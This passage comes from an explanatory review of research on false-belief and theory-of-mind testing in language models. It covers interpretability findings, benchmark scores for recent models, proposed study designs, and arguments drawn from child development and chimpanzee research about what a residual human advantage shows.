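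The direction also carried over to questions about what the character would do. Applying it there raised Mistral's False Belief accuracy from 30% to 40% and barely changed its True Belief accuracy. This makes it less likely that the direction reflects a rule specific to one question, though all the stories came from the same template.

#### Following information from one place to another

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model arrives at an answer, working mainly with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one character believes a container holds. If that character couldn't have seen it being filled, the right answer is "unknown".

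According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. It stores the marks for the character and the container together with the drink that belongs to them. To answer a question, the model uses the marks of the character and container in the question to find the right drink's mark, then uses that mark to retrieve the drink's name. They call each of these retrievals a lookback.

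The researchers tested this account by copying activations from one story into another. Suppose the model is reading a story that mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". The copied activations come from a second story, where the right answer is "tea" and tea is the first drink mentioned. If the model's later layers simply carried the answer, copying them would always produce "tea". But when the researchers copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". Those activations represented the answer as the first drink, so the model retrieved the first drink from the story it was reading. From layer 56 onwards, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the model had already retrieved the word from the second story.

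Another lookback deals with who can see whom. Some stories say that one character can observe the other's actions. Copying that sentence's activations into a story where the character couldn't see the other changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. This lookback bears most directly on beliefs, since the others would also help a model answer who filled what.

A link between one word and one answer cannot easily explain these results, but they are limited as evidence about the false-belief task. The researchers used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds but not how often. The main stories test ignorance, which is simpler than mistaken belief, although the researchers report that the mechanism also appears in the kind of stories that Zhu and colleagues used. The text explicitly states who can observe whom, and the prompt tells the model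 when to answer "unknown". All three models were instruction-tuned, so the mechanism may not come from plain text prediction.

*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identifies small, sparse patterns of parameters that affect how well a model performs on tasks that require reasoning about minds. The same patterns also affect how well the model locates information in its context and understands language in general. The model may therefore need these parameters to read any story, in which case damaging them would lower its false-belief score whether or not it represents beliefs.

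#### How both kinds of evidence can be right

A model could represent David's belief correctly and still give the wrong answer because "thinks" pushes it towards Start. So the internal studies and the crossover don't contradict each other, and they come from different models and stories.

Researchers could train probes on OLMo 2 13B and apply them to the True Belief passages that end in "thinks", where the model is wrong four times out of five. If the probes showed that David believes the wine is in the fridge while the model answered "garage", the model would have the right information but fail to use it. If the probes also pointed to the garage, the wording would have affected the model's representation of the belief itself. Researchers should train the probes on other stories and check that they can distinguish David's belief from Marta's. In their study of 41 models, Trott and colleagues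 suggest a related check of whether the same internal components are active across many different kinds of stories about beliefs.

### Checks for reading a false-belief score

- Find the accuracy for True Belief and False Belief passages separately, and for each ending within them. Judge the model by its weakest combination as well as its average.
- Ask how often the model is right in both versions of the same story. A general preference for one location cannot raise this figure.
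- See whether any passages avoid "thinks" and "believes". If none do, a high False Belief score may come from the verb.
- Look for questions about a character who always knows where the object is. The answers should not depend on what somebody else saw.
- Check that factual questions come in pairs with different answers, such as who stored the object and who moved it.
- If the stories include alterations, make sure that people have answered them too, and that the altered text doesn't contradict itself.
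- Where a claim rests on a model's internal activity, look for an experiment that changes the activity, a comparison with a random change, and results for passages the model gets wrong.

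## Judging models stronger than those tested

Researchers have applied the distributional baseline test to GPT-3 and to 48 open-weight models with up to about 72 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Trott and colleagues think it plausible that the best closed models would do better on the false-belief task. They didn't test those models because developers disclose too little about how they train them and about the hidden instructions, external tools and other additions that may run alongside them.

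### Why the test is hard to apply to them

The test needs the probability of each location, which some developers of closed models don't release.

Even with full access, one next-word probability doesn't capture how the newest models answer. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 write out a chain of thought first, so the probability of an answer depends on every chain the model might write:

p(garage) = sum over all chains of p(chain) × p(garage after that chain)

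Suppose 70% of a model's chains about David's story conclude that he will look in the garage and 30% conclude that he will look in the fridge. After each chain, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the location it reached and 0.01 to the other. Averaged over chains, "garage" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, and the log-odds are 0.83. But a researcher who reads the log-odds after a single chain will get either 4.6 or −4.6, depending on the chain.

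Researchers can get around both problems by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. This works only if the model's answers vary, and a setting called temperature controls how much they do. At a temperature of 0, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the counts don't show how probable the other location was. At 1, the counts approach the model's probabilities. De Haan and colleagues report that many reasoning models don't let users change this setting.

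Developers of the leading models train them with human feedback, rewards for correct answers and often images, as well as plain text prediction. Answers sampled from these models therefore can't be used to estimate what text statistics alone could produce.

### Early scores

Accuracy can be measured for any model that answers questions. Kosinski (2023) tested 11 models on 40 tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a preprint published in *PNAS* in 2024. Each task had a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts about these eight stories correctly. Smaller and older models solved none of the tasks, ChatGPT-3.5-turbo solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%.

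This rule is much stricter than counting individual passages. If errors were independent, a model would need to answer 98% of prompts correctly to solve 75% of the tasks, and people who are right on 82.7% of single passages would get 16 in a row right only about 5% of the time. The 75% and the 82.7% are therefore not comparable.

In a letter to *PNAS*, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that Kosinski's controls exclude simple rules of thumb but ask for tests of other explanations, especially associative learning. They draw on animal research, where a principle called Morgan's Canon recommends explaining behaviour by simpler abilities where possible. They doubt the principle is fully justified but warn against overlooking what association can achieve. A search found no published reply by Kosinski.

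The letter's objection applies to the claim that a model has a theory of mind. It matters less for the distributional baseline test, which measures how well a model can track false beliefs using associations learned from text.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, by James Strachan and colleagues, is the other well-known early comparison. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 matched people on the false-belief tasks and beat them on tests of irony and non-literal remarks. People were nearly perfect on the false-belief tasks, so they made too few errors to compare with the model's.

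In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the same false-belief items to 54 open-weight models. The models averaged 77.2%, compared with 98.3% for people. We can infer little about the strongest models from this average, because the sample includes models as small as 0.36 billion parameters.

### False-belief results for newer models

Standard false-belief stories no longer separate the best models. De Haan and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude three versions of the Sally-Anne story, and all four scored 100%. Claude also scored 100% with its reasoning turned off. This is weak evidence, though, because the story is famous and only three versions were tested.

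The same models did much worse on two of the altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues marked this answer wrong because the difference from the classic story should be obvious to anyone who pictures the scene. Every model scored zero on this type of alteration. Some people might also say "on the chest", so it would help to know how people answer.

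Tracking beliefs is harder in conversations than in short stories. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reran a fifth of FANToM, a 2023 benchmark in which people leave a conversation and come back after missing something. FANToM's strictest score requires a correct answer to every question about who knows or believes what in a scenario. On this score, GPT-4 reached 12.3% in 2023, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4% in the new run, and humans reached 87.5% in the original study.

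With 174 sets of questions, chance could move the 67.4% by about seven points in either direction, which is not enough to close the gap. But some answers in the key are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena and later greets Nina as if she were Elena. The answer in the key is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model's answer was that he believes she does, which makes sense if he has mixed the two women up.

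In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 40 people to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. The comparison isn't exact, because the people used a click-and-drag display and had to pass two easy tasks to take part.

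Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions. The table shows how four of the models did on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Brought about the beliefs | Answered all the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 350 (80%) | 338 (77%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 (48%) | 355 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 160 (36%) | 356 (81%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 148 (34%) | 370 (84%) |

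GPT-5 was the best of the four at producing beliefs and the worst at answering questions about them. Its two scores are similar, but it often succeeded at only one of the two on a given task. It produced the beliefs in 74 tasks where it got a question wrong, and failed to produce them in 62 where it answered every question correctly. Its success rate also varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base. Slater and colleagues say their results provide no information about whether models and people use similar processes.

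### Beliefs about beliefs

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote a new set of questions about nested beliefs and gave them to five models and a group of adults. GPT-4 performed at the adult level overall, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. GPT-4 did better than the adults on sixth-order questions.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that counting the beliefs in a question can overstate its difficulty. An example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the last move together, and saw each other watching, the answer is where the cake went.

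To measure this, they break the question into steps: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each step, they find the latest event in the story that determines the answer. The question's effective order is the number of different events. It is 1 when everyone watches together and can reach 4 only if each step depends on a different event.

They applied this measure to three existing benchmarks. In one, Hi-ToM, only three of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of 4. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. The audit didn't include the questions that Street and colleagues wrote, so it's unclear how much of GPT-4's sixth-order success such overlaps could explain.

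You et al. then wrote stories in which every question has its full effective order. The models gave open-ended answers, and the table shows the percentage correct.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

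The first-order scores are surprisingly low for models of late 2026, given that older ones were perfect on the Sally-Anne story. They show that success on short stories doesn't guarantee success on longer ones. They don't mean that the models would fail David's story, because the stories tested here contain many more changes of belief.

People found the questions difficult too. In a small pilot with three stories, participants got 33.3% right overall and about 9% at the fourth and fifth orders. GPT-6 Sol averaged 56.2% over all five orders but got most of the hardest questions wrong. Some of its advantage probably comes from having the story available while it answered, since the participants couldn't reread theirs.

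### What a human-level score would settle

None of these newer models appears to have a published accuracy on the 192 passages. If one of them scored 82.7%, it would match people's accuracy, and nobody could still argue that language models in general fall short of people on this task. But the score wouldn't determine the result of the distributional baseline test, as three hypothetical models show.

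Suppose that in each passage 82.7% of people choose the right location, that there are 613 human answers, as in the original study, and that the regressions leave out the cue, the order of locations and the story terms. The last column gives the likelihood-ratio statistic for adding the character's knowledge state to a regression that already includes the model's log-odds.

| Invented model | Answers right | Statistic |
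|---|---|---|
| Gives the right location 82.7% of the time in every passage | 82.7% | 0 |
| Always certain, and wrong on 33 passages that people find no harder than the rest | 82.8% | 168 |
| Always certain and always right | 100% | 0 |

The first two models are as accurate as people, but the first passes and the second fails badly. In the 33 passages where the second model is certain of the wrong location, 82.7% of people still choose the right one. The third model passes even though it makes none of the mistakes people make. Its log-odds take one value when the character missed the move and the opposite value when the character saw it. They therefore contain the same information as the knowledge state, so adding the knowledge state can't improve the fit.

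Frontier models may be close to the third case. A near-perfect model would probably pass the test, but its result would give no information about how people answer. Researchers would also have to run the comparison in reverse, as Trott and colleagues did. In that comparison, a model that is always right adds nothing to the knowledge state, because it can't predict which passages people get wrong.

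Some evidence suggests that the best models do not make human errors. In the experiment with coloured containers from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-5 was almost certain of the right container, but participants in Birch and Bloom's original study gave it a probability of only 59–71%. When participants knew where the object really was, they rated that place 11 percentage points higher, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. When asked to predict people's answers, GPT-5 came closer, but its estimate of 80–85% was still too high.

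Models can also show the same kind of effect as people but make different errors. Hou and colleagues asked models whether a letter matched the one two places earlier. Like people, the models were more likely to report a match for misleading letters than for ordinary ones. But they wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people.

If a developer has trained a model on feedback or rewards, even a passage-by-passage match with people would leave open whether text statistics alone can explain how the model tracks false beliefs. Researchers would need the same result from a base model.

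### A study that would extend the test

The best way to find out what each kind of training contributes is to follow one model through all of it. The study would have these steps:

1. Choose a model whose developer releases a copy after every stage of training, such as OLMo 3. Test the base model, the instruction-tuned versions and the reasoning version.
2. Give each version the same 192 passages, along with new stories that have never been public.
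3. Sample 100 answers per passage at a temperature of 1, both with and without written reasoning. Prompt the base model to reason by showing it a few worked examples that have nothing to do with beliefs.
4. Convert the counts to log-odds with ln((Start answers + 0.5) ÷ (End answers + 0.5)), and report how many answers named neither location.
5. Collect a fresh human sample with about 30 usable answers per passage.
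6. For each version, test whether knowledge state adds to the sampled log-odds, and whether the sampled log-odds add to knowledge state.

If all 100 answers are "garage", the log-odds are 5.3, though the true probability of "fridge" could still be as high as 3%. With an 80–20 split, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.25 for 100 answers and 0.56 for 20. Collecting fewer answers to save money would be risky, because the added noise could be mistaken for a residual effect. Collecting 100 answers to each original passage means 19,200 answers for each version and way of answering.

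For the versions that answer without reasoning, researchers can also read the log-odds directly and check that sampling gives the same result. This would connect the new data to the earlier studies.

The human sample has to be new because later models may have trained on the published answers from the original study.

Letting the base model write out its reasoning separates two explanations for any improvement. If it then accounts for the human effect, text prediction may be enough, and the earlier models may have fallen short only because they had to answer too quickly. If only the reward-trained version accounts for the effect, the extra training probably matters.

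A model that guesses between two locations will be right in some of many attempts, so showing that the base model sometimes succeeds wouldn't be enough. The proportion of right answers, and how well it predicts the human proportion, would be more informative.

No published study is known to use this design. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, from July 2026, still uses the GPT-3 study as its example for theory of mind. Kouwenhoven and colleagues and Rivière and colleagues have tested OLMo 2 on the 192 passages at different stages of its training, but they used the models' immediate preferences rather than sampled answers.

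OLMo models are much weaker than the leading closed ones, so the study might find that no version accounts for the human effect even if a stronger model would. Researchers could give the closed models the same passages and sample their answers. That would show how closely those models match people, but without access to their base models, researchers couldn't tell how much of the match comes from text.

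## Deciding what a remaining human effect shows

GPT-3 and all 41 open-weight models in the 2026 study left part of the human effect of knowledge state unexplained. Trott and colleagues conclude that people probably rely on something besides text statistics. Their argument has four steps:

1. A language model's log-odds show what text statistics predict for each passage.
2. When the regression already includes those log-odds, the character's knowledge still helps to predict people's answers.
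3. Text statistics therefore don't fully explain how people answer.
4. So people also use something else, such as an innate capacity or experience beyond language.

The regression result has the best support, although noisy log-odds could produce part of the effect. The other steps are less secure.

### What a model misses may still be in the text

A language model's predictions reflect only the regularities it learned. If the model succeeds, the text must have contained enough information for the task. Failure doesn't prove that the information was missing, because a better learner might have found it in the same text.

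In the OLMo 2 family, the 1B model never improved on the false-belief task, but the 13B model did, with much the same training text. The 1B model's failure therefore doesn't show that the text teaches nothing about what characters know. Likewise, whatever the 13B model fails to predict may still be present in text.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes language models as an existence proof that a statistical learner can acquire rules of grammar without innate ones. Failed models can't prove that such learning is impossible, however many there are.

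The researchers mostly limit their conclusions to what the evidence supports. In 2022, Trott and colleagues limited their claim to the statistics that GPT-3 reflects, although their abstract leaves out this limit and suggests that "other mechanisms are also responsible". In 2026, Trott and colleagues wrote only that human reasoning about mental states "might well depend on" other factors. They restricted their claims to the models they tested because nobody knows what a representative sample of such models would look like. Rivière and colleagues likewise conclude that language input was not enough for robust reasoning about beliefs in the models they studied.

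Even if text statistics can't explain people's answers, the missing factor might be something that helps people learn from language. Children hear words while they watch the speaker and the scene, and Trott and colleagues point out that this may let them learn more than a model could from the same words.

The missing factor may also not be specific to minds. Jones and colleagues found that GPT-3 did relatively better on control questions that didn't involve mental states, which could mean people have special resources for reasoning about minds. But GPT-3 also left a large human effect unexplained in the study of affordances, which suggests a more general gap in understanding everyday situations.

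### How much language children and models get

Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by age ten. The table compares the top of that range with the training text of three models.

| Learner | Amount of language | Multiple of 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged ten | 30–110 million words | 1 or less |
| GPT-3 | Over 200 billion words | Over 1,800 |
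| OLMo 2 | 3.9–5 trillion tokens | 35,000–45,000 |
| Llama 3 | About 15 trillion tokens | 136,000 |

Tokens are often shorter than words, so the last two multiples are somewhat too high. But published summaries can greatly understate the gap for recent models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes it as three to four orders of magnitude. Its own example compares Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens with 100 million words for a 13-year-old, a factor of 150,000, or just over five orders of magnitude.

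Most children pass false-belief tasks years before age ten, so a younger age is a better comparison. At the same yearly rate, a five-year-old has heard 15 to 55 million words, and GPT-3's training text is at least 3,600 times as large. The participants in the 2022 experiment were adults and had encountered more language, but even a billion words would be half a percent of GPT-3's training text.

A shortage of text can't easily explain why a model does worse than people when it has seen thousands of times as many words. People must be getting more out of the words they hear, or using something else as well. Trott and colleagues say people use language input more efficiently, but add that this may not be true of other kinds of input.

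The same ratios limit what a model's success could show about children. Suppose the task depends on a pattern that occurs once in every billion words. The pattern would appear about 200 times in GPT-3's training, while a child who hears 110 million words by age ten would have only a 10% chance of hearing it once. The model's success would show that the pattern exists in text, but most children couldn't have learned from it.

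Children might need less text than language models because their brains are much larger networks. Trott and colleagues cite an estimate of 150 trillion synapses in the adult neocortex, about 850 times the number of parameters in GPT-3, though they warn that the two are hard to compare. A very large network might be able to learn from millions of words what GPT-3 learned from billions, but no model has yet done this for false beliefs.

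### Models trained on child-sized text

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, argue that researchers who want to learn about people should train models with no significant advantage over humans. The BabyLM project follows this approach by limiting developers to 100 million words of training text. The text includes transcripts of speech to children, children's books and subtitles, but also Wikipedia, so it's still quite different from what a young child hears.

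*BabyReasoningBench* (2026) adapts classic experiments with children, including false-belief tasks, for models of this kind. No known study has used such a model as the baseline for the 613 human answers.

Rivière and colleagues found that the Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training, presumably including the point when they had processed about as much text as a child hears. This is only a hint about how a model trained on that much text would perform, because a model early in a long training run differs from one trained fully on a small collection, perhaps over many passes. Pythia's text was also not chosen to resemble children's experience.

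A failure by a child-sized model would be hard to interpret. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little text, a model's predictions depend heavily on its architecture, training procedure and random starting values. Unless those resemble something in people, the result may reflect the engineering more than the text. Also, all the human answers to the 192 passages come from adults, so a researcher would need some reason to think that adults answer from the statistics of the language they heard as children.

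The table shows what each result of the baseline test would mean if noise and the other statistical problems were solved.

| Result | Far more text than a child hears | A child's amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| No human effect remains | Text holds enough information, but children may not hear enough of it | Children could in principle learn to answer this way from words alone |
| A human effect remains | The model falls short despite a large advantage | The model may simply be a worse learner than a child |

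Researchers can learn more by varying the content of the training text as well as the amount. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, repeat a suggestion to train models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe". One model would train on the full collection, and a second on the same collection without the sentences that contain those words. A third, trained after removing an equal number of other sentences, would control for the amount of text. The comparison should use passages that end in "goes to get", because a model trained without the word "thinks" would be at an unfair disadvantage on passages that use it.

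If only the second model lost its sensitivity to what characters know, those sentences would matter for learning about beliefs, at least in models. Trott and colleagues propose similarly comparing models trained mainly on dialogue with models trained mainly on essays.

### Three readings of a partial success

GPT-3's answers depended on what characters knew, though less than people's did. Whether that counts as a limited ability to reason about beliefs depends on the task's construct validity, or whether the task measures what psychologists designed it to measure. Trott and colleagues describe three positions on this question.

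The "duck test" position is that behaviour should decide whether a system understands belief. Psychologists have credited infants and apes with some understanding of belief for passing versions of this task, so it seems inconsistent to dismiss the same evidence from a machine. On this view, GPT-3 has a weaker form of the human ability, and better models could have more of it.

An engineer can build a machine to pass a particular test without giving it the ability the test is meant to detect. Hu and colleagues give the example of the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks at its reflection. If the animal touches its own forehead, researchers infer that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself.

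A defender of the duck test can reply that this robot doesn't behave much like an animal that recognises itself, because it would still touch its forehead if someone put the dot on its knee. That's a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that success on one task is not enough.

The second position, "axiomatic rejection", is that a language model can't attribute beliefs to anyone, whatever it answers, because it has no body, no goals and no social life. On this view, if a model passes the false-belief task, the task must be flawed. Trott and colleagues compare this to other proofs by absurdity. In a well-known example, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent activity, which showed that a common way of analysing scans produced false positives.

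The salmon example is convincing because everyone agrees that the salmon was dead, but there is no such agreement about what language models can't do. The position also has a serious weakness, since no behaviour by any model could count against it.

Ullman takes a third position, that the task can be valid for people without being valid for models. Ullman argues that people judge intelligence partly by the process behind an answer, so psychologists can keep using the task and still doubt what a model's correct answers show. Similarly, an eye chart is still a useful test for most patients even though it doesn't measure the eyesight of one who has memorised the letters.

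This position needs evidence that people and models solve the task differently. Jones and colleagues object that people are also sensitive to word statistics and could be using the same accidental cues in the passages. The residual effect counts somewhat against that objection, because if people and GPT-3 relied on the same cues, GPT-3's log-odds should have predicted people's answers much better. But people might use those cues more consistently than GPT-3 does.

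Ullman's position best fits the evidence for OLMo 2 13B, because the model's answers about one character change with what another character saw. His position may not fit stronger models that don't make this mistake.

The task's validity for people is not settled either. According to Trott and colleagues, people who do well on one test of reasoning about minds often don't do well on another, and some of the tests predict social behavior poorly. A residual effect on the false-belief task is therefore evidence only about that task. Extending it to a general human "theory of mind" would require similar results on many other tasks.

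### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute over whether language models have a theory of mind comes from two meanings of "have". Suppose a person uses procedure *f* to get from a story to a judgement *M* about what a character believes, while a model uses *f′* to reach *M′*. Some researchers want to know whether the judgements match (*M* = *M′*), and others whether the procedures do (*f* = *f′*). A stricter claim is that the person and the model both use a theory of how beliefs cause actions, and work backwards from actions to beliefs. Hu and colleagues argue that tests should target the procedures, because nobody could list all the behaviour that reasoning about minds makes possible.

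The distributional baseline test compares people's judgements with a model's. If both used the same procedure in the same way, their judgements would match, so a reliable difference is evidence that their procedures differ in some way. A match would be much weaker evidence that the procedures are the same, because different procedures can give the same answer, as when one person multiplies two numbers and another looks up the product in a table.

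Even a model that accounted for every human answer to the false-belief passages could be producing those answers in a different way than people do. Brain researchers have faced the same problem. Trott and colleagues describe a study in which language models' internal representations predicted up to 100% of the explainable variance in brain activity. Some researchers took this as a sign that the brain also works by predicting words, but Antonello and Huth found that representations learned for other purposes, such as translation, predict brain activity about as well.

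A difference in procedure may also involve something other than reasoning about beliefs. Readers have to remember two places and notice who was in the room. Hu and colleagues call such requirements auxiliary demands. They recommend listing them, adding control questions, and testing people instead of assuming that people would get everything right. In one experiment they cite, people did worse on stories with changes such as transparent containers, although models did worse still.

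Putting a puppet show into words can add a demand to the task. Nobody watching Sam look at a bag of popcorn would wonder whether she could taste what was in it. But if a narrator writes that she "cannot taste what is in the bag", readers may suspect that this matters and that Sam will have to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues think people may be better than models at setting aside such hints.

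Researchers could use existing data to check one auxiliary demand, keeping track of where the object really is. GPT-3 answered both questions about the object's real location correctly for 86% of the passages, or about 165 of the 192. Researchers could repeat the baseline test on those passages alone. If the residual effect stayed about the same size, GPT-3's failure to track the object couldn't be the main cause.

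### The same argument about chimpanzees

Psychologists have argued since 1978 about whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know. In one kind of experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one and tends to go for food that the dominant one can't see. *Snipping or Editing?* sets out two explanations that the philosopher Elliott Sober compared:

- **Mindreading:** the low-ranking chimpanzee notices what the dominant one is doing, forms a belief about its mind, and acts on that.
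- **Behaviour-reading:** the low-ranking chimpanzee notices what the dominant one is doing and acts on that alone.

Behaviour-reading has one fewer step, which some researchers count in its favour. Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics go further and argue that experiments of this kind can't support mindreading even in principle. To predict a rival's action from what it sees, a chimpanzee has to know which situations allow a rival to see food, and that a rival who sees food will take it. That knowledge is enough to predict the action directly from the situation. Both explanations therefore predict the same behaviour. Philosophers call this the logical problem.

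Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, accepts that no single experiment can separate the two explanations. But she argues that the same is true of any scientific claim about unobservable things, because someone can always replace the theory with a list of observable regularities. Even a perfect mindreader has to infer mental states from what it can observe.

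Her solution is to look at many experiments together, using John Stuart Mill's method of agreement. If an effect occurs in many different situations that share only one feature, that feature is probably connected to it. If chimpanzees react the same way to a turned head, closed eyes and a barrier, and the three have nothing observable in common, the best explanation is that the chimpanzees group them by whether the rival can see.

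Halina says an observable cue common to all the experiments would undermine this conclusion. The philosopher Robert Lurz has proposed "direct line of gaze" as such a cue, but in one study the chimpanzees had to judge what someone could potentially see, with no gaze to follow. Halina also objects that sceptics tend to invent a new behavioural rule after each result, so their explanation makes no predictions.

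Negative results can also mislead. In 1996, Povinelli and Eddy found that chimpanzees mostly ignored whether a person could see them begging for food. The chimpanzees had to choose between two people, which took hundreds of trials to teach them. When later researchers used one person at a time and no training, the chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether that person could see. The unfamiliar task probably caused part of the original failure, and an unfamiliar task could also contribute to a language model's failure.

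The animal evidence has not persuaded everyone. In *Animal mindreading*, Heyes describes a field in which many enthusiasts have become sceptics and researchers struggle to imagine alternatives to full mindreading. Halina's examples also involve tracking what others see, which is simpler than tracking what they falsely believe.

### What varied cues would require of a language-model study

The logical problem also applies to the story of David and his wine. A language model that represents David's belief must have inferred it from the words of the story, so some rule always leads directly from those words to "garage". One set of similar stories can't show whether the model uses that rule or a representation of David's belief.

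Jones and colleagues present their six tests as a step towards Halina's proposal. Those tests mostly vary the ability, from tracking beliefs to interpreting a white lie, while her method requires different signs of the same mental state. For false beliefs, a study would need to do the following:

1. **Vary how characters miss the move and how they find out about it.** David might stand at the window with the curtains drawn, or leave the house and follow everything on a security camera.
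2. **Include situations that are rare in text.** A chimpanzee is unlikely to have learned a separate rule for every experiment, but a model trained on trillions of tokens could have learned one for closed eyes, one for walls and one for telephone calls. Invented situations are harder to cover this way, such as a basket with a bell that David can hear from upstairs.
3. **Search for a common verbal cue.** Researchers could train a simple word-counting program to separate True Belief from False Belief stories, then test it on kinds of situation that it hasn't met. If it does better than chance, the stories still share a cue.
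4. **Ask people about every story,** since some unusual situations will confuse them as well.
5. **Report the result for each kind of situation.** With 12 kinds, a model with no sensitivity would shift in the right direction on at least ten of them only about 2% of the time, assuming the kinds are independent.

Passing on the new passages would be stronger evidence that a model tracks false beliefs than passing on the existing ones. Researchers could then run the baseline test separately for each kind of situation. If the remaining human effect were small when a character leaves the room but large when the answer depends on curtains or bells, the model would probably lack information about sight and sound.

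Researchers can record and change everything that happens inside a language model, which they can't do with a chimpanzee, so they don't have to rely on behaviour alone.

### Candidates for the missing factor

The main candidates for explaining the remaining human effect are an innate capacity, social experience and perception. The baseline test can't distinguish between them because a model trained only on text lacks all three, so the effect would look the same whichever one was responsible.

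An innate capacity is the hardest to establish this way, because researchers would first have to rule out everything people learn outside language. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) deals with a similar inference. People find it harder to learn a language after childhood, while language models stay much more adaptable late in training. The study treats this as strong evidence that the human pattern is not an inevitable result of experience alone, but only weak evidence that innate mechanisms cause it.

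Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, is more confident that innate knowledge matters, though he is writing about language, not beliefs. He stresses that the training of networks is a poor match for human experience. That mismatch limits what we can infer from a network's success, and it equally weakens any inference from a network's failure to an innate human capacity.

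The best evidence for social experience comes from the deaf children who missed early conversation and did worse on false-belief tasks. But conversation supplies both language and contact with other people, so even this evidence doesn't separate their effects. None of the instruction-tuned models accounted for the human effect, but the little human feedback they get, in the form of ratings of a chatbot's replies, is a poor substitute for years of living with other people.

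Perception might help because people know from experience what it's like to miss something that happens behind a door. Sight may not be essential, though. Trott and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Bedny and colleagues reporting that growing up blind does not change the neural bases of theory of mind. But blind people still hear, touch and move around, which a text-trained model does not.

These factors could also work only in combination. Trott and colleagues suggest building each one into a model's training or design. Researchers could start with four models that learn from the same text: one with text alone, one with added video, one that also interacts with other agents, and one with both additions. A fifth could have a built-in record of who has seen what. The baseline test would show which additions reduce the residual effect, and whether video and interaction reduce it more together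 than their separate effects would predict. If adding video removed the residual effect, perception would be one possible explanation for it, though the effect in people might still have another source.
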